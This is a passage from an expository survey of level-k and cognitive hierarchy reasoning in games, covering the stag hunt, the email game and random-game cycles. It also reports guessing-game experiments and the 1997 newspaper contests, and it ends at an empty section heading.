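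How quickly players reach 1 depends on level 0. If level 0 names 50, level 1 names 49, level 2 names 48, and level 49 is the first to name 1. If level 0 names 100, level 2 names 98, and level 99 is the first to name 1, which is the most levels the theorem allows. If level 0 draws every number with equal probability, levels 1 and 2 both name 1. Level 1 does so because 1 wins against both 1 and 2, while every other number wins against at most one number.

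Cohen and Li (2026) explain in *Cursed Rationalizability* that the result also holds when players have private information. In one of their examples, conditions are good with probability 3/4 and bad with probability 1/4. Player 1 knows the conditions and participates only if they are good. Player 2 must decide whether to enter without knowing them. Her payoff is 0 if she stays out and 1 if she enters and player 1 participates. If she enters and player 1 doesn't participate, her payoff is −1 in good conditions and −5 in bad ones. Since player 1 stays out only in bad conditions, her expected payoff from entering is 3/4 − 5/4 = −1/2.

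A level-1 player 2 may think that player 1 is equally likely to participate in all conditions. If she puts that probability at two thirds or more, she enters. A level-2 player works out that player 1 participates only in good conditions, and stays out. Cohen and Li compare the level-2 player with a "cursed" player, who knows how often player 1 participates but ignores the connection with conditions. The cursed player expects to lose 2 on average when player 1 is absent, so she values entering at 3/4 − 2/4, or 1/4, and enters however many steps she reasons. Further steps correct a mistake that lies only in the level-0 assumption, but not one that players repeat at every step.

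### The stag hunt and the choice between equilibria

If a game has several equilibria, level 0 can determine which one the higher levels play. In the stag hunt, each player chooses either a risky option, H, or a safe one, L. H pays 1 if everyone else also chooses H and 0 otherwise. L always pays x, a number between 0 and 1. Everyone choosing H is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing L, though it pays less.

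A level-1 player believes that each of the others flips a coin to choose between H and L. With two players, the chance that the other chooses H is 1/2, so she chooses H if x is below 1/2. With three, the chance that both others choose H is 1/4, so she chooses H only if x is below 1/4. In general, if level 0 chooses H with probability h and there are n players, the threshold is hⁿ⁻¹. If x is 0.4, two level-1 players both choose H and earn 1 each, while three level-1 players all choose L and earn 0.4 each.

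If it is an equilibrium for everyone to play like level 1, the higher levels do so too. In the level-k model, a level-2 player expects everyone else to play like level 1, so her best response is to do the same. Camerer and colleagues prove that this is also true in the cognitive hierarchy model. Once players at level k all choose a pure equilibrium strategy, a level-(k+1) player expects the same mixture of opponents as they did, plus some level-k players. The equilibrium strategy is a best response to that mixture, which is why level-k players chose it, and to the level-k players, because it is an equilibrium. It is therefore a best response to the two combined.

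If x is 0.4, more thinking will therefore not get three players to the better equilibrium. With tau at 1.5, the cognitive hierarchy model predicts that 89 percent of players choose H in groups of two and 89 percent choose L in groups of three. Camerer and colleagues note that this fits experiments in which larger groups more often end up in the worse equilibrium.

### Raising the level and raising tau

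Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, notes that players' beliefs in the level-k model get further from any fixed description of the population as their level rises. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player's beliefs about how many people are at each level get closer to the truth as her level rises, and the choices of successive levels settle down, though not necessarily on an equilibrium.

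This is easy to work out for the linear rule. Let mₖ be the average choice of players at levels 0 to k, f(k) the share of players at level k, and F(k) the share at levels 0 to k. A level-k player chooses c + bmₖ₋₁, and adding her level to the average gives

mₖ − x* = (mₖ₋₁ − x*) × [1 − (1 − b) f(k)/F(k)].

With tau fixed, there are hardly any players at high levels, so f(k)/F(k) soon becomes tiny and the factor in brackets is almost 1. The average then stops moving towards the equilibrium. The table shows this for a guessing game with p at two thirds, level 0 at 50, and a group so large that a player's own number barely affects the average.

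| Level | Level-k model | Hierarchy, tau = 1.5 | Hierarchy, tau = 3 | Hierarchy, tau = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 22.2 | 26.7 | 25.0 | 23.2 |
| 3 | 14.8 | 23.9 | 20.6 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 9.9 | 22.8 | 18.2 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 22.4 | 16.3 | 8.1 |
| Limit | 0 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 3.7 |

With tau at 1.5, the population's average number is 33.5, and two thirds of that is 22.3. A player at a very high level picks this winning number instead of 0 because she knows that many others will pick much higher numbers. As levels rise in this model, players' choices approach the best response to the real population, which is the equilibrium choice only if the population plays the equilibrium too.

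Choices can also move closer to equilibrium when players believe that others are at a mixture of levels. With b at −1, an equilibrium of 40 and a level-0 choice of 50, level-k choices alternate between 30 and 50 indefinitely. In the cognitive hierarchy model with tau at 1.5, levels 1 to 4 choose 30, 42, 40.8 and 40.6, and choices barely change at higher levels. A level-2 player expects some people to choose 50 and others 30, and these deviations from 40 mostly cancel out.

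If tau itself rises, so that the whole population thinks harder, f(k)/F(k) gets close to 1 for any given level k, because far fewer players are below level k than at it. The factor in brackets then gets close to b. If b is between −1 and 1, multiplying enough of these factors makes the distance from equilibrium arbitrarily small. The limits in the table therefore fall towards 0 as tau rises, but slowly. Estimates of tau are usually between 1 and 2.

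Camerer and colleagues prove more generally that, as tau rises without limit, the model's predictions converge to any equilibrium that can be reached by finitely many rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. Level-1 players never choose a weakly dominated strategy, because level 0 plays every strategy with some probability. If tau is very large, a level-2 player believes that nearly everyone is at level 1, with a few people at level 0, so she also avoids strategies that become weakly dominated after the first deletions. The same argument applies to level 3 and so on. They add that the model does not converge to equilibrium in every game.

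Strzalecki shows that this difference between the models entirely changes the outcome of Ariel Rubinstein's email game. Two generals must each decide whether to attack an enemy who is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy is weak, each general gets 1 when both attack, but a general who attacks alone loses 2. A general who attacks a strong enemy always loses 2, and one who doesn't attack gets 0. When the enemy is weak, the first general's computer emails the second's. The computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. Each message has a small chance of getting lost.

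Iterated deletion rules out attacking no matter how many messages get through. A general who has received nothing won't attack, so a general who can't be sure that the other received anything won't either, and the argument continues one message at a time. Suppose level 0 always attacks. In the level-k model, the number of messages a general needs before attacking goes up by about one for every two levels, so in the limit nobody attacks, as in the standard prediction. But in the cognitive hierarchy model, there is some number of messages after which generals at every level attack, because they believe that the other general is probably several levels below them and will attack.

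Strzalecki shows that this remains true if up to a third of players can reason without limit, as long as they know how many others can't. He discusses an experiment by Camerer in which everyone who saw six or more messages attacked in the early rounds. After several repetitions, players needed more messages before they would attack, and in the end they stopped coordinating. Play was close to the cognitive hierarchy prediction at first and moved towards the standard one with repetition.

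### How often chains cycle in random games

The results so far concern games with a particular structure. To find out how common convergence is in general, researchers draw every payoff at random and have two players take turns best-responding to each other's last choice. A level-k chain in a two-player game consists of two such sequences. One starts from Column's level-0 choice. Row's level-1 choice is the best response to it, Column's level-2 choice is the best response to Row's level-1 choice, and so on. The other starts from Row's level-0 choice.

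Both sequences must reach the same equilibrium for the chain to settle. Suppose two friends want to meet at either the station or the café and don't care which. Level-0 Row goes to the station and level-0 Column to the café. At level 1, Row goes to the café and Column to the station, and at level 2 they swap again. They miss each other at every level, although their interests are identical. If they took turns to respond, they would meet after one move.

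In *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*, Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) calculated the chance that players who take turns best-responding to each other reach a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. If each of two players has m choices and m is large, this chance is about √(π/m), which is 18 percent for 100 choices and less than 6 percent for 1,000. If level 0 picks a single choice at random, the chance that a level-k chain settles is at most this high, because the chain contains two such sequences, one starting from each player's level 0, and both have to reach the same equilibrium.

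Taking turns always leads to an equilibrium in potential games, in which some function of everyone's choices goes up whenever a player improves her own payoff. The game with the two friends is a potential game, so this guarantee doesn't extend to the level-k model. With three or more players, the order of moves matters a lot. If they move in a fixed order, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium goes to 0 as the game gets larger. If a random player moves each time, the chance goes to 1, provided a pure equilibrium exists. A level-k chain differs from both of these cases because everyone moves at once.

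Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026), in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, describe the cycles themselves. In a finite two-player game without ties, taking turns always ends in a cycle, and a pure equilibrium is the shortest possible cycle, in which the two choices are best responses to each other. Their results depend on how the two players' payoffs are related:

- If the payoffs are independent, there is one pure equilibrium on average, and about 37 percent of large games have none. The average number of cycles of any length is about half the natural logarithm of the number of choices, which is between 3 and 4 for 1,000 choices. The longest cycle grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices.
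- If the game is symmetric, so that both players face the same payoffs with the roles swapped, there are almost two pure equilibria on average, and the number of cycles is about three quarters of the logarithm.
- If one player's gain is the other's loss, pure equilibria almost disappear. With ten choices each, fewer than 1 game in 9,000 has one.
- If the players always get the same payoff, every cycle is a pure equilibrium, and their average number is about half the number of choices.

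Even a slight overlap of interests helps players reach equilibrium. Karelas and colleagues cite work by Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, who let the two players' payoffs be equal with some fixed probability and otherwise independent. However small that probability, players who take turns choosing their best response almost always reach a pure equilibrium in large games. Karelas and colleagues also cite simulations by Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer of several ways of learning, including level-k reasoning, in which a game's best-response cycles predicted whether players would converge.

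These figures describe all possible games, but economists don't study a random sample of them. In many of the games they study, players gain from matching or slightly undercutting each other, and this structure determines how the chain behaves. The best-known cycle comes from the simple 11-20 game, in which each player wants to ask for exactly one unit of money less than the other.

### Opponents who may think as far as oneself

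Level-k play reaches equilibrium only in some games, partly because no player considers that the others might be like her. Levin and Zhang (2022), in *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium*, drop this restriction. In their model, NLK, a player believes that each opponent is naive with probability λ, and otherwise a player like herself, with the same beliefs. She and the players like her best-respond to this mixture. If λ is 0, the model gives Nash equilibrium. If λ is 1 and naive players are level 0, it gives level 1. In a version with a hierarchy, the naive opponent is one level below the player, and λ = 1 gives the whole level-k model. Levin and Zhang prove that every finite game has an NLK equilibrium for any value of λ.

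The game of chicken illustrates this. Two players who both choose Dove get 30 each, two who both choose Hawk get 0, and if they differ, Hawk gets 70 and Dove 20. Against a level 0 player who chooses at random, Hawk gets 35 on average and Dove 25, so level 1 chooses Hawk. Level 2 then chooses Dove, level 3 chooses Hawk, and the choices keep alternating at higher levels. In NLK, if λ is above two thirds, both players choose Hawk, because each thinks the other is likely to be naive and may well choose Dove. If λ is below two thirds, one player choosing Hawk and the other Dove is an equilibrium, as in the standard theory, and so is a particular random mixture.

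In the guessing game with p at two thirds and a large group, an NLK player who expects naive players to average 50 picks the x that solves x = 2/3 × [50λ + (1 − λ)x], so

x = 100λ/(1 + 2λ).

The guess falls smoothly from 33.3 to 0, rather than in steps, as λ falls from 1 to 0. When λ is 0.4, the guess is 22.2, the same as a level-2 player's. A guess of 22 could therefore come from someone who thinks everyone else is at level 1, or from someone who thinks 60 percent of the others reason as she does.

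Levin and Zhang find that λ varies sensibly with the players. They used data from the centipede game, in which two players take turns either ending the game and taking most of a pot of money or passing and letting the pot double. The standard prediction is that the first player ends the game immediately. The best-fitting λ was highest when all the players were students, lowest when all were chess players, and in between when a chess player faced a student. In auction data, λ was lower for experienced bidders than for inexperienced ones. But in data on repeated guessing games, neither the simplest NLK model nor the simplest level-k model predicted choices well, although Nash equilibrium did much worse.

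A serious objection to letting players think about others like themselves, as NLK does, is that each player must find a best response to a group that includes people making the same choice. Crawford and colleagues argue that people depart from equilibrium mainly because they are reluctant to solve this kind of circular problem. Camerer and colleagues tried a version of their own model in which players know that others think as far as they do, and it fitted five data sets worse than the original. NLK may still describe what players choose, but it is less convincing as a description of how they reason.

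### Stopping because of beliefs

Liu and Ziegler connect the levels to equilibrium reasoning in another way, by treating a level as a belief about the opponent rather than a limit on ability. They give each player a label k. Players with label 0 get the same payoff whatever happens, so any behaviour is rational for them, including whatever the analyst assumes for level 0. Every other player is certain that her opponent's label is one below her own. All players are rational, everyone believes this, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without limit.

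The paper then counts the rounds of reasoning a player carries out about the other's rationality. With fewer than k rounds, a player with label k may make any choice that survives that many rounds of ordinary deletion. At k rounds, only the level-k choices remain. These players can reason further, but they act as if they stop at step k because their beliefs leave nothing more to work out. If ordinary deletion solves the game in k rounds or fewer, it leaves one choice before level-0 behaviour affects the result.

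This depends on players being certain that the opponent is exactly one step behind. Liu and Ziegler also consider players who may hold any belief that puts the opponent's label below their own. A player with a higher label can hold any belief that a player with a lower label can, so the set of possible choices never shrinks as the label rises. In the undercutting game with level 0 at 50, a level-1 player names 49, a level-2 player may name 49 or 48, and a level-49 player may name anything from 1 to 49. Higher levels therefore make the equilibrium possible without ruling out the other choices.

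Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that a choice in an experiment is consistent with as many rounds of reasoning about rationality as the rounds of deletion it survives, and no more. In the undercutting game, a level-3 player names 47, which survives 53 rounds. An observer who sees 47 may be right to call the player level 3, but can't conclude that she was unable to reason further.

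## Guessing games with other multipliers, limits and targets

The multiplier, the range of allowed numbers and the rule for the target determine how many steps it takes to get from a starting guess to the equilibrium. In Nagel's games with a multiplier below 1, no finite number of steps reaches the equilibrium of 0. In other guessing games, the equilibrium is two steps away, or only a few points from where people start. If people take one or two steps whatever the game, their first guesses should be much nearer to equilibrium in these other games.

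### Guesses from 100 to 200

*Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"* (Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, 1998) introduces the guessing game with a story about developers choosing where to build resorts along the coast of a long, thin country like Chile. Natural attractions lie at the country's northern tip. The airport will then go at the average location of the resorts and attractions, and the resort closest to it gets extra visitors. With seven resorts and three attractions, for example, the airport's distance from the tip is 0.7 times the resorts' average distance. The developers are therefore playing a guessing game with p = 0.7, and in equilibrium they all build at the attractions.

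Groups of seven played this game in the laboratory with p at 0.7 or 0.9 and guesses from 0 to 100. Other groups of seven guessed between 100 and 200, with p at 1.3 or 1.1. Since the target then lies above the average, the equilibrium is for everyone to pick 200, and deletion works upwards from 100. With p at 1.3 it takes three rounds:

1. The average is at least 100, so the target is at least 130. Delete everything below 130.
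2. The target is now at least 169. Delete everything below 169.
3. The target is now at least 219.7, which is above the limit, so 200 is always the closest number.

With p at 1.1, the lowest remaining number rises more slowly, through 110, 121, 133.1, 146.4, 161.1, 177.2 and 194.9, and reaches 200 in the eighth round. The chain of level-k choices is shorter because it starts at 150. With p at 1.3 it runs 195, 200, and with p at 1.1 it runs 165, 181.5, 199.7, 200. (A player in a group of seven who allows for her own number's effect on the average reaches 200 one level earlier in both games.)

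Camerer and colleagues give the first-round results:

| p | Range | Rounds of deletion to equilibrium | Level that reaches equilibrium | Level-1 choice | Players | First-round average | Most common guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 100–200 | 3 | 2 | 195 | 71 | 150.0 | 150 |
| 1.1 | 100–200 | 8 | 4 | 165 | 69 | 152.1 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 0–100 | no finite number | none | 45 | 67 | 49.4 | 50 |
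| 0.7 | 0–100 | no finite number | none | 35 | 69 | 38.9 | 35 |

Players did not start closer to equilibrium when they needed fewer levels of reasoning to reach it. Those who needed two levels started 50 points away on average, and those who needed four started 48 points away. Players with p = 0.7 started nearest, although no finite level reaches their equilibrium.

The averages near 150 suggest that there were few level-1 players. If a third of the players with p at 1.3 had picked 195 and the rest had guessed at random, the average would have been 165. The best-fitting tau is 0 with p at 1.3 and 0.1 with p at 1.1. Camerer and his colleagues think that people have trouble seeing that they should choose very large numbers when p is above 1. This can't be the whole explanation, because Nagel's players with p at four thirds raised their guesses to an average of 60 on a scale that ended at 100.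 One difference is that a single step of reasoning leads to 67 in Nagel's game, well inside the range, but almost to the upper limit with p at 1.3.

Camerer and colleagues report that players learned quickly in the games with p above 1, and here the number of steps plausibly matters. Suppose everyone copies the previous round's target. With p at 1.3, an average of 150 leads to 195 in the second round and 200 in the third. With p at 1.1, the group needs three rounds after the first to reach 200. With p at 0.7, the average goes from 38.9 to 27.2, 19.1 and 13.3, and never reaches 0. A short chain of steps helps players who can see the last result, even if they would not have worked through the chain in their heads.

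### Equilibria inside the range

In all these games the equilibrium is at one end of the range. Adding a constant to the average moves the equilibrium inside the range. If the target is p times (average + c), the equilibrium is pc/(1 − p), by the formula for linear rules.

With a target of 0.7 times (average + 18), the equilibrium is 42. Starting from 50, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 choose 47.6, 45.9 and 44.7, with each level closing 30 percent of the remaining distance to equilibrium. Because the starting point is only 8 points from equilibrium, a level-1 player is already within 6 points of it.

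Nagel ran a game of this kind with 34 players in groups of seven. The first-round average was 49.5 and the most common guess was 48. The average was 7.5 points from equilibrium, much closer than in her original game. But players may have come this close without reasoning about each other, since the middle of the range is only 8 points from equilibrium.

Estimates of depth are unreliable in such a game. Every level from 1 upward picks a number between 42 and 47.6, so the cognitive hierarchy model can only produce an average of 49.5 if nearly everyone is at level 0. Camerer and colleagues' estimate of tau is 0.2, which puts 82 percent of players at level 0. Random choices would have had a standard deviation of about 29, but the actual figure was 7.7, so most of these players were not choosing at random. They probably started near 50 and adjusted a little.

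Small steps between levels can also produce very high estimates of tau. Camerer and colleagues report an interior game with its equilibrium at 72. The 49 people who played for 1 dollar per round averaged 54.8, which gives an estimated tau of 2.0, and the 14 who played for 4 dollars averaged 61.0, which gives 4.9. Camerer and colleagues attribute the high values to the small steps in these games. One target with this equilibrium is 0.8 times (average + 18), and successive steps of reasoning from 50 then give 54.4, 57.9, 60.7 and 63.0. Each step moves the guess by about three points, so a difference of six points looks like two extra steps or more. In Nagel's game with p at two thirds, the first step alone moves it by 17 points. An estimate of almost five steps from 14 people is weak evidence that higher stakes make people think harder, though they may well do so.

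In the extreme case, the equilibrium is the starting point itself, so level 0 and every higher level choose the same number. Güth and others found that groups came closer to an interior equilibrium and got there faster, but Sutan and Willinger (2005) point out in *Why do we guess better in negative feedback situations?* that this equilibrium was at 50. Crawford and colleagues make the general point that in simple games the low levels often choose what equilibrium predicts, though their reasoning is different.

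### Targets that fall as the average rises

Sutan and Willinger studied guessing games in which a higher average guess lowers the target. In their example, if all farmers expect a high price, they plant a lot, and the price turns out low. They set the target at 100 − p × the average guess, so the equilibrium is 100/(1 + p), which is 60 when p is two thirds and 80 when p is one quarter.

The chain of guesses starting from 50 alternates above and below the equilibrium. With p at two thirds it runs 66.7, 55.6, 63.0, 58.0, and with p at one quarter it runs 87.5, 78.1, 80.5, 79.9. Deletion also narrows the range from both sides. With p at two thirds, the target can't be below 33.3, then can't be above 77.8, then can't be below 48.1. The remaining interval shrinks by a third in each round, as in Nagel's game, but here both ends move toward a number between them.

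In the experiment, 128 students played ten rounds in groups of eight. The first-round average was 56.5 with p at two thirds and 78.0 with p at one quarter, both within four points of equilibrium. With p at two thirds, more than 82 percent of the numbers chosen from the fifth round on were between 58.7 and 61.1. Another 32 students played a game with a target of two thirds of (average + 30), whose equilibrium is also 60. Their choices moved towards 60 but were still below it in the tenth round.

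Sutan and Willinger suggest that people think of numbers as points on a line and scan the numbers in between when they move from one to another. With a falling target, people would scan past the equilibrium several times and get a better idea of where it is. The experiment recorded only choices, so it can't test this. Their estimates of tau, 1.55 with p at two thirds and 0.94 with p at one quarter, are also hard to interpret, because with those values the standard hierarchy formula gives averages of about 60 and 72, not 56.5 and 78.

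A simpler explanation is that mistakes cancel out. The hierarchy model, with tau between 1 and 2, predicts an average between 59.0 and 60.2 for the game with a falling target and between 52.4 and 54.1 for the comparison game. With the same depth of reasoning, the average is thus much closer to 60 when the target falls. This fits the later paper *Guessing with negative feedback* (Sutan and Willinger, 2009), which found guesses closer to equilibrium with a falling target although the estimated depth of reasoning was no different.

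*The strategic environment effect in beauty contest games* (Hanaki, Sutan and Willinger, 2016) tested this explanation by varying group size. It used two targets, both with an equilibrium of 60. The rising target was 20 plus two thirds of the others' average, and the falling target was 100 minus two thirds of the others' average. The table shows both models' predictions, assuming that level-0 players choose 50 on average and that tau is 2.

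| Level | Level-k, rising target | Level-k, falling target | Hierarchy, rising target | Hierarchy, falling target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 59.3 |
| 3 | 57.0 | 63.0 | 55.5 | 59.8 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 | 59.8 |

In the level-k model, a player at any given level is equally far from 60 in both games. In the hierarchy model, a level-2 player with a falling target picks 59.3, because the two levels below her guess on opposite sides of 60 and their errors mostly cancel out. With a rising target, both lower levels guess below 60, and so does she. The cancelling requires enough opponents for their mistakes to offset one another, which cannot happen with only one opponent.

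Hanaki and colleagues had 1,153 business school students play both games once, without seeing any results in between, in groups of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 or 16. The closest guess won 8 euros. In groups of two, three and four, the typical distance from 60 was about the same in both games. In larger groups, the median distance was greater with the rising target than in the other game: 1.7 times as large in groups of five, about 3 times in groups of six and eight, and 2.2 times in groups of 16. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared each student's two guesses.

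These results count against the exact level-k model, which predicts no difference for any group size. They do not show that players believe in a mixture of levels, because the level-k model also predicted a difference, for groups of three or more, once Hanaki and colleagues added random errors to it. In the experiment, the difference appeared only in groups of five or more.

### Guesses on the whole number line

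In *(De)-Anchoring Beliefs in Beauty Contest Games*, Benhabib, Duffy and Nagel (2019) let players pick any number, positive or negative, so there was no middle of the range to serve as a natural starting point. The target was p times the average of the others' numbers, and players earned 100 points minus the square of their distance from it. If p is between −1 and 1, the only equilibrium is still for everyone to pick 0.

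If guesses have no limits, deletion can't remove any of them, because every number is a best response to some average. With p at two thirds, for example, 600 is the right choice for someone who expects the others to average 900. The level-k chain still works, but Benhabib and colleagues suggest that 0 becomes the obvious starting point, because it is the middle of the number line. Level 1 and all higher levels then also pick 0.

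Forty students in Pittsburgh played this version first. With p at two thirds, their guesses averaged about 14, compared with 36.7 in Nagel's sessions, and 55 percent of them picked a number from 0 to 10. Nobody picked a negative number. The comparison is imperfect because Nagel's players were in another country more than twenty years earlier and competed for a prize, though Benhabib and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the payoff rule made no difference. Benhabib and colleagues also excluded guesses above 100 or below −100, which were 1.4 percent of the guesses in their whole experiment.

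An average of 14 is closer to equilibrium, but it doesn't match the prediction of the chain from 0. A level-1 player who picks 14 expects the others to average 21. The guesses also didn't cluster clearly around any steps, so it is hard to tell what starting point most of these students used.

*Bounded rationality in Keynesian beauty contests* (Mauersberger, Nagel and Bühren, 2019) lists results from games that add 10 to the target. These games separate the effect of the starting point from that of the equilibrium. The table compares the student averages, with Benhabib and colleagues' game in the first row.

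| Target | Equilibrium | Students' average, any number allowed | Students' average, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 × average | 0 | 14.0 | 36.7 |
| 2/3 × average + 10 | 30 | 14.5 | 42.1 |
| 1/3 × average + 10 | 15 | 14.6 | not listed |
| 4/3 × average + 10 | −30 | 15.8 | not listed |

Without limits, the students averaged about 15 in all four games, although the equilibria range from −30 to 30. This average was almost exactly at equilibrium when the equilibrium was 15 and about 46 points away when it was −30. In the game with the equilibrium at 30, removing the limits moved the average slightly further from equilibrium, from 12 points above it to 15 points below. The most common guess in that game was 10, the constant in the target, which suggests that many students started there. The first two steps from 10 are 16.7 and 21.1, compared with 43.3 and 38.9 from 50.

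With a multiplier of four thirds, each further step of reasoning moves the guess away from the equilibrium at −30. Starting from 10, the successive guesses are 23.3, 41.1 and 64.8. The 17 students in this game averaged 15.8, and 13 economists averaged 31.9. These groups are too small to establish a difference, but it is in the direction the model predicts if the economists thought further ahead. In the game with the equilibrium at 30, where further steps move the guess towards equilibrium, the economists averaged 20.8 and were closer to equilibrium than the students.

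Benhabib and colleagues also tried giving players a better starting point. In one version, each player received a private number, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution around 0, and her target was that number plus p times the average of the others' choices. Since the private numbers average 0, it is an equilibrium for everyone to pick her own number. A level-1 player who expects the others' choices to average 0 also picks her own number. Choices varied less than in the game without private numbers, and guesses no longer rose with the multiplier. Students who played the versions with private numbers first gave lower and less scattered guesses in the plain game afterwards, although they had not seen any results. They had apparently learned to use 0 as a starting point.

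### Private signals and the wish to coordinate

In the games so far, a player's only task is to predict the others. Investors and firms also want to be right about the world, for example about what a company is really worth. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, combined the two aims. They based their game on a model by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which each player tries to match both an unknown number θ and the others' choices. A player who chooses a when the others average m earns

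2000 − (1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − λm)²,

or 0 if this is negative. The weight r, between 0 and 1, measures how important it is to coordinate with the others. The multiplier λ does the job of p, and was one half in three of the four versions and 1 in the other.

Players don't know θ, but they see two equally accurate signals of it. On a scale where one signal is 0 and the other is 100, the best estimate of θ is 50. The best response is then 50(1 − r) plus rλ times the average a player expects from the others. Level 0 picks a number between the signals at random, so it also averages 50. If everyone sees the same two signals and λ is one half, the chains look like this:

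| Weight on coordination | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.15 | 50 | 46.3 | 46.0 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| r = 0.95 | 50 | 26.3 | 15.0 | 9.6 | 4.8 |

When r is low, one step practically reaches equilibrium. When r is high, the game is close to Nagel's with p at one half, and each level chooses a clearly different number. If the second signal is private, a player must also guess what the others saw. Her best guess of another player's private signal is 50, her own estimate of θ, so she expects the others to estimate θ at 25. Choices then fall faster from one level to the next. With r at 0.95 and λ at one half, successive levels choose 14.4, 5.9 and 3.9, approaching an equilibrium of 3.3.

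Sixty students played in groups of four that changed every round. They played ten rounds at each of six values of r, in the order 0.15, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95, 0.3 and 0.65, and saw the results after each round. The researchers split each set of ten rounds in half. They counted a player as following a level if her choices in a half were closer to that level than to any other, and on average less than 10 points from it on the 0 to 100 scale. The table shows the percentage who did so.

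| Version | r = 0.15 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.65 | r = 0.8 | r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One private signal, λ = 1 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| One private signal, λ = 1/2 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 35 | 12 | 19 |
| Both signals public, λ = 1/2 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 53 | 65 | 91 |
| Both public, λ = 1/2, choices only between the signals | 5 | 36 | 18 | 64 | 64 | 86 |

With public signals and a strong wish to coordinate, nearly everyone followed one of the model's levels. The model's predictions got worse as coordination mattered less (lower r), and with private signals they were poor at every value of r. Experience doesn't explain the pattern, because r was 0.95 in the fourth set of rounds and 0.3 in the fifth.

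Players were also further from equilibrium in the games that need the fewest steps of reasoning. With both signals public and no limits on choices, the average distance was 23 points when r was 0.15 and 13 points when r was 0.95. At 0.15, all levels from 1 upward predict about 46, and hardly anyone came within ten points of that, which was close enough to count as following a level. This suggests that the students weren't simply taking the midpoint of the two signals as their estimate of θ. If so, the model failed at the estimate that every level starts from, before any reasoning about the others. However, the scale exaggerates some of the misses, because a small difference in the actual choice becomes a large one when the two signals are close together.

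Students who followed a level with public signals and a high r usually stayed at it or moved to a higher one. Shapiro and colleagues take this as evidence that they were reasoning in steps, although players who learned from each round's results would also move up. With private signals, students who followed a level early on often stopped following it or moved to a lower one. Each version had only 11 to 19 players, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between public and private signals at high r is too wide for that to matter much.

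## Newspaper readers, experts and students: how far different players go

Most of the choices described so far came from students who had a few minutes to think and could win a small prize. In 1997, three publications printed the guessing game for their readers, who had at least a week to think, could consult anyone they liked and could win a much larger prize. Researchers have also run the game with chief executives, fund managers and game theorists. These groups differ widely in how far they carry the reasoning. Other experiments that changed the opponent or the reward help separate players' ability from their beliefs about others.

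### Three contests in the press

The economist Richard Thaler ran a contest in the Financial Times while Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Nagel were running one in Expansión, a Spanish business daily, and neither side knew of the other's plan. Selten and Nagel ran a third five months later in Spektrum der Wissenschaft, the German edition of Scientific American. All three contests used a multiplier of two thirds. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999), a working paper that became a journal article (Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues, 2002), compares them.

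| | Financial Times | Expansión | Spektrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers allowed | whole numbers, 0 to 100 | 1 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Prize | two business-class return tickets to New York or Chicago | 100,000 pesetas (about $800) | 1,000 marks (about $600) |
| Time to enter | 13 days | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Entrants | 1,476 | 3,696 | 2,728 |
| Average | 18.91 | 25.47 | 22.08 |
| Winning number | 13 | 16.99 | 14.7 |

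The most popular choices in all three contests were about 33, about 22 and the equilibrium (0 or 1, depending on the rules), with a smaller peak near 15. Nagel and colleagues found no entrant whose comments described stopping at exactly four steps, and the paper's title refers to this jump from two or three steps to infinitely many. On average, 13 percent of entrants chose the equilibrium, while nobody chose it in the first round of Nagel's sessions with students.

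The researchers had little control over who entered and how. One reader of Expansión emailed friends to start a chain letter asking people to enter 100, which would have raised the target and let him win with a high number. The Financial Times illustrated the rules with an example in which 20 won, and its readers chose fewer numbers above 50 than the other readers. Once Nagel and colleagues left out numbers above 50, they found no significant difference between the British and German entries.

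To estimate how many people took each number of steps, Nagel and colleagues treated the choices as a mixture of random numbers, for level 0, and four bell curves. They fixed one curve close to the equilibrium and estimated the centres of the other three from the data. In the newspaper contests, these centres were 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8 that the chain from 50 gives. The table shows the estimated percentages for the newspapers and for some smaller groups.

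| Group | Players | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory | 86 | 34 | 38 | 18 | 10 | 0 |
| Students in class | 138 | 31 | 20 | 27 | 9 | 14 |
| Students with a week to answer | 119 | 23 | 22 | 12 | 36 | 7 |
| Newspaper entrants | 7,889 | 27 | 11 | 23 | 12 | 27 |
| Economists and game theory students | 146 | 11 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 55 |

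The last column includes people who picked numbers up to about 10, so its 27 percent for newspaper entrants is larger than the 13 percent who chose the equilibrium itself. Nagel and colleagues estimate that the share of Barcelona students near equilibrium was lower among those who had a week than among those who answered in class. This doesn't support their suggestion that extra time leads more people to the equilibrium. The students with a week were, however, much more likely to choose numbers near 15, which would have been excellent choices in any of the newspaper contests.

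### What the entrants wrote

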